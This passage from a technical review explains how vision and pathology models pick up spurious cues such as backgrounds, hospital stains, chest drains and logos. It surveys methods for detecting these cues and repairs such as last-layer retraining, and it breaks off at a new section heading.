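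By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. All five features were spurious for the space bar, miniskirt and seat belt classes. The researchers favoured classes on which models had very high or very low accuracy, so these rates don't describe ImageNet as a whole.

They then added noise to the highlighted regions of 65 photographs per feature and measured how an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy changed. Its accuracy on drakes (male ducks) was 95.4% without noise. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This is direct evidence that those regions affect the prediction. But the noise leaves the water visible, so some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar texture it adds. The method also misses cues that have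 no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for cues strong enough to produce a class prediction without the object. They split each class score into contributions from different patterns of variation among the training images:

score for class k = constant + Σ_l α_l

Each α_l is the contribution of one pattern, which can combine many numbers in the embedding. To see what a pattern represents, one can start with a plain grey image and change it to make α_l as large as possible. For one hummingbird pattern, the result looked like a bird feeder with no bird.

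A researcher took about 13 hours to check ten patterns for each of the 1,000 classes, and a second person reviewed the ones marked spurious. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Feeders are clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images, so a cue can become strong even when it is usually absent.

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched millions of real photographs for ones showing the cue without the object. Several classifiers labelled empty feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Ordinary test accuracy wouldn't reveal most of these mistakes, because a test set of ImageNet's classes has few photographs of empty feeders.

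The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. For each class, they calculated the probability that a classifier gives a higher class score to a random photograph of the real object than to a random photograph of the cue alone. This probability is 1 for a classifier that always scores the object higher.

| Network | Pre-training | Average over 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to resist small changes | ImageNet | 0.630 |
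| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| ViT-L/14 | Captions, then ImageNet | 0.912 |

ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Pre-training on it helped, perhaps because the network had learned to treat a feeder as a separate object. These scores are useful for comparing networks, but they don't show how often such mistakes happen in practice, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers had got wrong.

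### Removing one token at a time

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) removes parts of the image instead. A vision transformer turns each square of an image into a token, which is a list of numbers. ViT-B/16 normally uses 196 tokens but also works with one missing, so the gap doesn't have to be filled with a colour that might itself affect the prediction.

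If ŷ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, the influence of token k is

Δ_k = ŷ − (ŷ with token k removed)

The researchers then use a box that someone has drawn around the object to compute two scores:

A-TSI = average Δ outside the box ÷ average Δ inside it

M-TSI = largest Δ outside the box ÷ largest Δ inside it

A score above 1 means the tokens outside the box had more influence. M-TSI is better at finding small, strong cues such as watermarks, which an average over the whole background would dilute.

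Kang and colleagues compared three ViT-B/16 models, one trained with labels, one with DINO (a predecessor of DINOv2 that also learns without labels) and one with MAE, which trains a model to fill in hidden patches. The table gives average scores for the 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly, leaving out images where the object's bounding box covered almost the whole image.

| Score | Size of the object's box | Labels | DINO | MAE |
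|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-TSI | All sizes | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI | 1–40 tokens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| M-TSI | 121–160 tokens | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| A-TSI | All sizes | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI | 1–40 tokens | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| A-TSI | 121–160 tokens | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

DINO has the lowest overall scores and MAE the highest, so the training method matters even when the architecture is the same. MAE's high scores fit the idea that restoring hidden patches teaches a model about backgrounds, but the model trained with labels scores nearly as high. On images that at least one model got wrong, DINO and MAE have almost the same M-TSI scores, at 0.83 and 0.84, and the model trained with labels scores highest at 0.94.

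M-TSI is higher for small objects, but A-TSI is lower. The higher M-TSI would fit earlier evidence that models rely more on the background when the object is small, but part of the increase may arise because small objects cover fewer tokens. If an object covers 20 of the 196 tokens and influence were random, the most influential token would lie outside the box about 90% of the time.

A high score also doesn't always mean that the model used a spurious cue. The space bar, the puck and the ping-pong ball had the three highest M-TSI scores for every model. Some of these objects are so small that they fit in a single token, and the model probably infers them from the rest of the scene. In other classes, the high score comes from an inaccurate bounding box. In one photograph of rapeseed, the box surrounds only a few plants, although the whole field is rapeseed.

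The scores can also miss a background cue, because the method removes only one token at a time. If a lake covers 100 tokens and the model can recognise water from any ten of them, removing one makes no difference. Every water token would then have an influence of zero, even if removing the whole lake would change the prediction.

### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for cues in the connections between a model's internal features. Each layer of a vision transformer contains a small network that transforms the tokens. The researchers train a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of these networks using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They infer what a feature represents from the images that activate it most. One feature might respond to wheels and another to school buses.

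Each feature has one set of weights for detecting its pattern and another for passing information to later layers. The strength of the connection from feature s to a later feature t is

strength = (sum of the vectors that s adds to the layers in between) · (vector that detects t)

These vectors are the same for every image, so the connections describe the model in general. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of features a concept circuit.

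One method for finding a class's spurious cues starts with the feature that most influences the class's score, then looks for earlier features that connect strongly to it. It counts how often each earlier feature and the chosen feature are active together in images of the class, using three datasets to reduce the bias of any single one. The method flags an earlier feature as spurious if the connection is strong but the two are rarely active together. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, matching earlier findings by Neuhaus and colleagues.

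This rule would miss many common background cues. Ducks are usually on water, so a water feature with a strong connection to "duck" would also be active in most duck photographs, and the rule would treat it as a legitimate cue. The rule could also wrongly flag a part of the object that is rarely visible, such as the underside of a wing.

The researchers tested the connections by replacing the activations of ten important features per class with their average values. Across 50 ImageNet classes, this lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, DINO's from 76% to 62% and the label-trained model's from 70% to 44%. Replacing random features had little effect. They chose the ten by multiplying each connection's strength by how often its two features were active together. Choosing by strength alone lowered CLIP's accuracy only to 48%, because some strong connections join unrelated features that are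 rarely active together. This is a problem for the search, which flags strong connections between features that are rarely active together. The test supports the circuits as a whole, but it doesn't show that graffiti in particular affects the freight-car prediction.

Chen and colleagues used Waterbirds training images with known backgrounds to find features that belonged to the circuit for water scenes or the circuit for land scenes, but not both. In a CLIP model with a linear probe, averaging out these features raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71% and lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. Averaging out the same number of random active features lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%. The selected features therefore affected the predictions, but finding them required background labels.

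### Editing an image until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image is a photograph edited to show what the classifier would predict if something in it were different. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* presents DiDAE, a method that makes such images by editing an embedding and turning it back into a picture. DiDAE needs an encoder, an image generator that works from the encoder's embeddings, and a dictionary of embedding directions that may correspond to concepts. For ordinary photographs, it uses a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP.

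The search has four steps:

1. Fit a simple approximation of the classifier using as few dictionary directions as possible, and keep those directions as candidates.
2. Move a photograph's embedding along one candidate direction v, giving z′ = z + δv. The size of the step, δ, takes the feature to the highest or lowest value found in real images.
3. If the approximation predicts a different class for z′, generate the edited picture and give it to the real classifier.
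4. Encode the edited picture again. If the classifier's answer has changed and the feature has moved in the intended direction, count a verified flip.

Suppose the approximate score is 1.2 in favour of "freight car", and each unit along a direction changes it by 0.4. The edit must lower the feature by more than 3 units to change the answer. If real images only allow a reduction of 2 units, the score falls only to 0.4 and the program skips the edit.

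One test of this method used a linear probe on DINOv3 that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The direction with the most verified flips changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came second with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third. Pictures of the track edits showed that this direction represented a view straight down a receding track, often without any train, and the probe labelled such empty tracks "freight car". Looking for the most active feature in the dataset would have found "trains", which doesn't help tell the two classes apart.

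In another test, on crocodiles and lizards, some edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass and left the lizard unchanged, and the classifier's answer changed. This is close to a background swap, but nobody had to choose the backgrounds in advance.

Checking the real classifier makes a large difference. The researchers trained another probe on photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, selected so that water jets predicted "fireboat". Editing the water-jet feature changed the approximate answer 444 times, and 92 of these changes were verified as flips. Editing a feature automatically named "hertfordshire" changed the approximate answer 309 times, but only 4 of these changes were verified. A ranking based on the embedding alone would have put the "hertfordshire" feature second.

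However, the generated picture can change more than the intended feature. On ImageNet, the tracks edits often rebuilt the whole scene instead of just adding rails. DiDAE checks that the chosen feature changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. A verified flip therefore shows only that the edited picture as a whole changed the answer, and a person still has to decide which difference was responsible. The classifier's dependence on a background cue may also cause few errors in practice. Before any repair, the freight-car probe misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars photographed with tracks.

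### Does the prediction depend on the feature?

A classifier may ignore a feature inside the model, so finding the feature doesn't show that a prediction depends on it. A correlation between the feature and the model's output doesn't show this either.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for such correlations in models that match images with text. They rank a set of images by how well each matches a query, write captions for all of them automatically, and compare how often each thing appears in the captions:

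over-representation = share among the top-ranked images − share among all images

For the query "person", one model favoured smiling faces by 12 percentage points in one collection and 6 in another. Captions can reveal such a difference even if they are imperfect. If the captioning program mentions a smile in 80% of smiling pictures and 5% of the others, a true difference of 20 points appears as (0.80 − 0.05) × 20 = 15. But a search for "waterbird" among bird photographs could return many lakes even if the model used only the birds, because waterbirds are often on lakes. Searching for very similar images with different labels also finds only possible cues, which need a separate test.

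The methods differ in what they change to test a suspected cue:

| Method | What it changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps from gradients | Nothing | Sensitivity to very small changes |
| Singla and Feizi | Adds noise to a region | Loss of accuracy |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Uses other photographs that show only the cue | Whether the classifier still predicts the class |
| Kang and colleagues | Removes one token | Loss of confidence in the correct class |
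| Chen and colleagues | Averages out groups of features | Change in accuracy |
| *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* | Edits the embedding and generates a new picture | Whether the classifier's answer changes |
| Parent and colleagues | Nothing | Over-representation in top-ranked images |

Adding noise, removing a token, averaging out features and editing a picture are all interventions, because they change something and measure the effect on the model. Photographs of the cue alone are a weaker test, since they can differ from photographs of the object in many other ways. They also test whether the cue is enough to produce the prediction, while removal tests whether the prediction depends on the cue. Suppose a hummingbird adds 5 points to the "hummingbird" score, a feeder adds 3, and the best competing class always has 2. The classifier then labels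 an empty feeder "hummingbird", because 3 is more than 2. But removing the feeder from a photograph of a hummingbird doesn't change the label, because 5 is also more than 2.

Once someone has named a cue, researchers can run a more controlled test. To test the graffiti cue, for example, they could add graffiti to photographs of passenger cars, add a neutral pattern of the same size to copies of the same photographs, and compare how often the classifier predicts "freight car" for each set.

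## Context cues in medical images and wildlife photographs

In medical images, the misleading context is often something that a doctor wouldn't notice or would know to ignore, such as the tint of a stain, the make of a scanner or a tube in the patient's chest. In wildlife photographs, it is the background that a fixed camera captures in every shot.

### Hospital traces in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains, mounts on glass and scans. Laboratories do this in slightly different ways, so one hospital's slides may look more purple than another's. A scanned slide is too large for an encoder, so software cuts it into squares called tiles. A pathology foundation model is an encoder pre-trained on millions of tiles, usually without labels.

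A pathology encoder learns features of hospitals for the same reason that other encoders learn features of scenes. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain that pre-training without labels rewards features that capture recurring structure, and a laboratory's stain recurs on all its slides. In contrastive training, for example, two crops of one tile share the same stain, slice thickness and scanner, so encoding these helps to match the crops. Random colour changes make the stain a less reliable cue, but they don't hide the sharpness of a scanner's images.

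Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tried to predict the hospital from the embeddings of nine pathology encoders. For lung tumours from five sources, linear probes were more than 90% accurate with most encoders. For lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals, they were almost perfect. Stain normalisation, which recolours every tile to match a common reference, lowered accuracy only to somewhat over 80% and 97%, respectively, for most encoders. The hospitals also differed clearly along the directions of greatest variance in the embeddings, which a linear probe with a penalty on its weights tends to favour.

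### When one hospital has more cancer

A trace of the hospital does no harm by itself. It becomes a spurious cue when one hospital supplies more of the cancer images than another. To measure the effect, Kömen and colleagues trained linear probes to tell tumour from normal tissue in tiles from the two Dutch hospitals. Every training set had 30,000 tiles, half of them from each hospital and half of them showing a tumour. Only the pairing changed:

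| Tumour share, first hospital | Tumour share, second hospital | Tiles that break the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No pairing |
| 67% | 33% | 10,000 |
| 83% | 17% | 5,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

The test tiles had the opposite pairing, with all the normal tissue from the first hospital and all the tumours from the second. Accuracy was above 90% after training on the balanced set and substantially lower after training on the 83% set. With the last set, it was below the 50% expected from guessing. Stain normalisation helped with the unbalanced sets, but accuracy stayed far below the balanced result.

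The last row overstates the problem, because "tumour" and "first hospital" are the same label in that training set, so the probe can't learn which one the user wants. The 83% set is a fairer test because the hospital and the label don't match in 5,000 of its tiles. The frozen encoders supplied the hospital feature, and the probe learned to use it because the training tiles were unbalanced.

The hospital a sample comes from can also be legitimate evidence of cancer. Suppose 80% of the samples at one hospital are malignant, and a tile's appearance is three times as likely in normal tissue as in malignant tissue. The odds of cancer are then 4 × 1/3, which is a probability of 57%. This calculation is valid only if 80% is the rate among the hospital's own patients. In a research collection, it may instead reflect which slides the hospital chose to contribute. Even when the rate is right, a pathologist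 may want a model to judge the tissue alone and then take the hospital's cancer rate into account separately. The training images can't be used to make that choice, so the people who specify and approve the diagnostic test have to make it.

### The robustness index

Embeddings from almost every pathology encoder reflect both the tissue and the hospital, so researchers have tried to measure which has more influence. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) took the 50 nearest neighbours of each tile and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

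They also examined the mistakes of a classifier that labels each tile by its nearest neighbours. For the cancer types they used, tiles came from five centres, so by chance a neighbour that contributed to a mistake would come from the tile's own centre about 20% of the time. With the Phikon-v2 encoder, the closest such neighbour came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues used a different formula in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. It counts only neighbours that can separate the two influences:

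robustness index = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue type from another hospital, and OS is the number with another tissue type from the same hospital, both summed over all tiles. For a tumour tile, neighbouring tumour tiles from the same hospital don't count, because either the shared tissue type or the shared hospital could explain why they are close. An index of 1 means that closeness among the counted tiles depends on tissue type, and 0 means that it depends on the hospital.

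The study tested 20 encoders on about 100,000 tiles, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind it, a tile's hospital could be identified from its embedding with 88% to 98% accuracy, and every encoder had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and correlated with the amount of training data (0.69). Encoders trained on images with text also did comparatively well. In one example, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

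Grisi and colleagues calculated the index for 20 pathology encoders on lymph-node tiles from two hospitals, and added a DINOv2 encoder that had learned only from ordinary photographs. These are some of their results:

| Encoder | Tissue type recognised | Hospital recognised | Robustness index | Tiles where the hospital dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 22.5% |
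| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 (ordinary photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 34.5% |

The recognition figures come from a vote among each tile's nearest neighbours, and guessing would score 50%. CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tissue equally well but are far apart on the index, so a good score on the diagnostic task is a poor guide to the hospital's influence. DINOv2 had no special training on tissue, yet the hospital can be identified from its embeddings 91% of the time, and it scores higher on the index than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. Specialised pre-training improved tissue recognition in every case, but it often strengthened the hospital signal too.

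The last column uses a measure that Grisi and colleagues propose because the index leaves out many tiles. On this dataset, fewer than half of the tiles had any SO or OS neighbours close enough to count. Their margin instead searches outward from every tile until it has found five neighbours of each kind:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) ÷ (d_OS + d_SO)

d_OS and d_SO are the average distances to the two kinds of neighbour. Distances of 0.30 and 0.20 give a margin of 0.20, the median for the two best encoders. Even the best encoders had some tiles with a negative margin, which means that the wrong tissue from the same hospital is closer than the right tissue from the other hospital.

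The margin also predicts how much accuracy a downstream classifier loses. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on datasets in which hospital and tissue type were increasingly linked. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets. At hospitals outside the training data, the correlations were lower, between 0.64 and 0.85, partly because a probe can fail there for reasons other than the link it learned.

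### Whole slides and attempted remedies

A diagnosis normally depends on a whole slide. Averaging over its tiles might reduce some of the problems seen with single tiles, but it can't remove a trace of the hospital that is present in all of them. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested whole-slide diagnosis with six frozen encoders on skin, breast and lung cancer. A small trained network combined the embeddings of a slide's tiles into one prediction. As the researchers strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides, accuracy generally fell on test slides where the two were unrelated.

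They then tried ComBat, a method from genetics that estimates how each hospital shifts and scales the measurements, then reverses those changes. Their score, which averages accuracy over all strengths of the link, got worse in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, network and dataset, possibly because a hospital's average embedding also reflects its patients. If most of a hospital's slides show cancer, subtracting the average may also remove some of the evidence for cancer.

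Corrections applied after pre-training were more successful in the *Nature Communications* study. BIFOLD reports that they substantially reduced the risk of hospital-related errors, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that even combining stain normalisation with a correction of the embeddings didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy.

Changing the encoder seems more promising. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten pathology encoders in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of Phikon-v2 clustered by medical centre, regardless of whether a tile showed cancer. Afterwards they clustered by tissue, even though the tiles came from five centres that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned encoders also did better on average on three sets of other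 pathology tasks, so the added robustness didn't remove useful information. The gain was uneven, however, and the older Phikon encoder only went from 0.01 to 0.24 on the lymph-node tiles.

Some tests that varied only staining and scanning had more favourable results. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* studied soft-tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is consistent with the other results, because a classifier can cope with an unfamiliar stain and still use the stain as a cue if it is correlated with a diagnosis in the training data.

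### Text, logos and people

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for misleading cues in encoders with no classifier attached. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's movements. The researchers applied a type of attribution map to pairs of images with similar embeddings to show which regions made each pair similar.

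PubMedCLIP, an image encoder made by fine-tuning CLIP on medical images and their captions, gave two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients similar embeddings largely because both had writing on them. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* traces this reliance on text to CLIP, whose caption-matching task rewards recognizing any words in the image.

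Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a classifier for COVID-19 on PubMedCLIP's embeddings. It reached 88.6% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative X-rays. But some of the negatives came from an old US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, while all the positives came from a newer collection on GitHub. The classifier got every NIH image right but wrongly labeled 40% of the negative GitHub images as positive, or about ten of only 25 images.

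The paper attributes such misleading cues mainly to how the encoders learn and less to the data. In this example, though, the downstream training data made it very useful for the classifier to tell the two image collections apart. Of the 2,992 training images, 272 were positive, all from GitHub, and 2,552 were negatives from NIH. A rule that called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have been right on 94% of the training images. The encoder's sensitivity to writing in the images may have made the collections easier to distinguish.

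The researchers also trained linear classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using four ResNet-50 encoders. In one task, the classifiers had to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the researchers added a logo to every test image. In the other, the classifiers had to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, and the researchers tested them only on photographs with people in them, with the classes rebalanced.

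| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

When comparing images of garbage trucks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from pairs of crops, relied on the trucks themselves, whereas CLIP relied on a logo in the corner. In photographs of fish, all three encoders responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that a person in the middle of a photograph tends to survive cropping, so people are useful for matching the crops.

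The logo result is easier to interpret than the fish result because the trucks are the same with and without the logo. Removing the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%. Photographs of fish with people may be harder for other reasons, such as a hand covering part of the fish. SimCLR lost 3.6 points on these photographs and Barlow Twins lost 7.5, but the encoder trained with labels also lost 2.0, so perhaps only 1.6 and 5.5 points of their losses come from how they were trained.

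An angler in a photograph can be legitimate evidence of the fish's species, since people pose with some species more than others. This cue might be good enough for sorting holiday pictures, but not for checking a catch, where someone is holding every fish. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* has the practitioner look at examples of each feature and mark it as evidence for the class or as a confounder.

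### Tokens and drains in chest X-rays

Researchers had already found similar problems in X-ray classifiers before medical foundation models became common. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined images from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of one system's images and 1.2% of the other's, so ranking the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network can identify the hospital from small details, such as the metal tokens that Izmailov and colleagues mention, which mark a hospital's X-rays.

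The other well-known case concerns pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In a large public collection from the NIH, most of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) found that a network trained on this collection did much worse on patients without a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) gives the AUC as 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

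Networks that detect pneumothorax in chest X-rays usually start from ImageNet weights. ImageNet may help a network detect tubes and lines, but it has no pneumothorax label, so the network must learn the link between chest drains and the diagnosis from the X-rays used for training. A drain is good evidence for finding old cases in an archive but nearly useless for finding patients who need treatment, because a patient with a drain already has a doctor who knows about the problem. Whether the network should use drains therefore depends on the tool's purpose, which the clinicians who commission it should decide.

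Newer models can show the same weakness without any downstream training. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), Sourget and colleagues tested models trained on X-rays and text. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reports that these models' zero-shot results resembled the earlier results. The pre-training text is a likely source of the weakness, since radiologists who describe a treated pneumothorax often mention the drain.

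Treated and untreated cases may also differ in how easy they are to see, so a difference in AUC doesn't prove that the drain is responsible. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) sets up a more controlled comparison. In its training sets, 75% of pneumothorax cases have a drain, while its test sets have equal numbers of images with every combination of drain and diagnosis. One of the two collections it uses has no drain labels, so the researchers trained another network to find drains. That network had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and they kept only its most confident predictions. Some images are probably still in the wrong group, which would make the measured effect less clear.

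Current X-ray encoders also retain some information about where an image was taken and on what equipment. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier used the embeddings to identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy and the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy. These figures may overstate how much the embeddings reveal, because if a few manufacturers and institutions supplied most of the images, always guessing the most common ones would also do fairly well. The figures also don't show that any diagnosis depends on this information.

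### Cameras that never move

Ecologists fix cameras to trees or posts, and passing animals trigger them. Each camera takes thousands of pictures of the same rocks and bushes, and some species visit it far more often than others. A classifier can therefore learn to predict "deer" from a particular fallen log.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, built a test from the photographs of twenty camera traps. Recognition systems did very well on new pictures from cameras in the training set, but poorly on pictures from other cameras. Accuracy fell more for identifying species than for locating animals. Lighting, distance to the animals and the mix of species also change between sites, so reliance on familiar backgrounds may not explain the whole drop. An encoder pre-trained on other photographs can supply a feature that represents a log at one site, but the classifier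 can only learn which animals pass that log from the labelled downstream data.

Knowing the site often helps identify the animal. If 98% of the animals a camera has photographed were deer and 2% were wild boar, and the shape in a blurred night picture is ten times as typical of a boar as of a deer, the probability of a boar is still only about 17%. That is correct as long as the mix of animals stays the same. If boar have since become as common as deer, the probability is about 91%, and a classifier that still relies on the old mix will miss many of the boar. An ecologist estimating the usual population might accept the site as evidence, while one watching for an invading species would want to exclude it.

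## Whether the features or the final classifier are at fault, and what repairs achieve

A repair that changes only one part of a model can help locate the fault. If a new final classifier on the same encoder makes the model much less dependent on the background, the embedding must already have contained enough information about the object. If even a well-chosen classifier does badly, the embedding itself is at fault.

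### Replacing the final classifier

Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on Waterbirds in four steps:

1. Fine-tune an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the training set in the usual way, without background labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the final linear classifier.
3. From the validation images, which do have background labels, keep the whole of the smallest group and an equal number of random images from each of the other groups.
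4. Compute the embeddings of these images and fit a new linear classifier to them, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to exactly zero.

They repeated the last two steps ten times with different random images and averaged the weights. The new classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the average gives most weight to birds in their usual habitat, where the background helps. On CelebA portraits labelled by hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

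The two-input ridge example shows why balanced data has this effect. If each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, the averages of x₁x₂ and x₂y are zero, and the two equations become

(1 + λ)w₁ = 1

(9 + λ)w₂ = 0

With λ = 1, the shape weight is 0.5 and the background weight is zero. The background coordinate is still three times as large as the shape coordinate, but it no longer helps predict the label.

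This agrees with the researchers' tests on grey backgrounds, in which networks trained on biased images recognised the birds well once the scenes were removed. In the same experiment, a network trained only on birds against grey had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on ordinary images, compared with 91.9% for a network trained on birds spread evenly over both backgrounds. The network trained on grey can't have learned to associate water with waterbirds from those images, so either it inherited a response to scenes from ImageNet or the unfamiliar scenes disturbed its features. In both cases, it needed to see scenes in training to learn to ignore them.

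Retraining the classifier also helped with ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and trained a classifier on top of it for the nine classes of ImageNet-9. After training on the original images, it correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds and 86% on random backgrounds. Training it on images with random backgrounds improved both results, as well as accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings, which it hadn't seen in training. Training on a mix of random-background and original images reduced accuracy on the originals only slightly.

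Retraining the final classifier can't remove every preference, however. When an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, the same ResNet-50 predicts the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture therefore seems to lie in the encoder.

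The Waterbirds result doesn't rule out a fault in the encoder, since the encoder still supplies the background feature. Retraining shows that a classifier can perform well even with this feature left in the embedding.

### Robust training mostly changes the last layer

Before this result, researchers often assumed that the whole network needed special training to avoid spurious cues. The best-known method is group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, which uses group labels to focus training on whichever group has the highest loss. Izmailov and colleagues asked whether such methods produce better features or only a better final classifier. They trained networks in different ways, then retrained the last layer of each on balanced data.

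On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO gave 90.6%. Retraining the last layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. On six datasets, two of them text, no robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. On most datasets, retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests their last layers were already close to optimal.

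Weight decay had a similar effect on CelebA. The network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best network, and the highest afterwards.

On chest X-rays, by contrast, retraining often failed to improve the detection of pneumothorax in patients without a drain. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the original classifier already weighted the features correctly. If so, any remaining gap in detection between patients with and without a drain must come from the features or from cases without a drain being harder to detect. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested retraining on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues.

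### Comparing encoders by retraining

The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of robust training method. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds, covering many architectures and kinds of pre-training. Before retraining, many had worst-group accuracies around 20%, with little relation to their average accuracy. After retraining, the networks with the best average accuracy also tended to have the best worst-group accuracy.

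The strongest model was a ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet. Retraining raised its worst-group accuracy from 88.9% to 97.2%. Earlier work had suggested that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but there was no clear difference between the two types in these experiments.

They also compared five starting points for a ResNet-50: random weights, ImageNet labels, and three methods that learn from ImageNet without labels (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). After retraining, pre-training with labels gave the best results, and the label-free methods did almost as well. Starting from random weights gave far worse results on Waterbirds and on satellite images, and somewhat worse results on CelebA.

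These comparisons measure how well a linear classifier can use the core cue when the training data are balanced, but they don't show which encoder would rely least on the background in an ordinary linear probe. An encoder with a strong scene feature and an equally strong bird feature could rank first after retraining and still do badly on biased data.

### Birds that the encoder already knows

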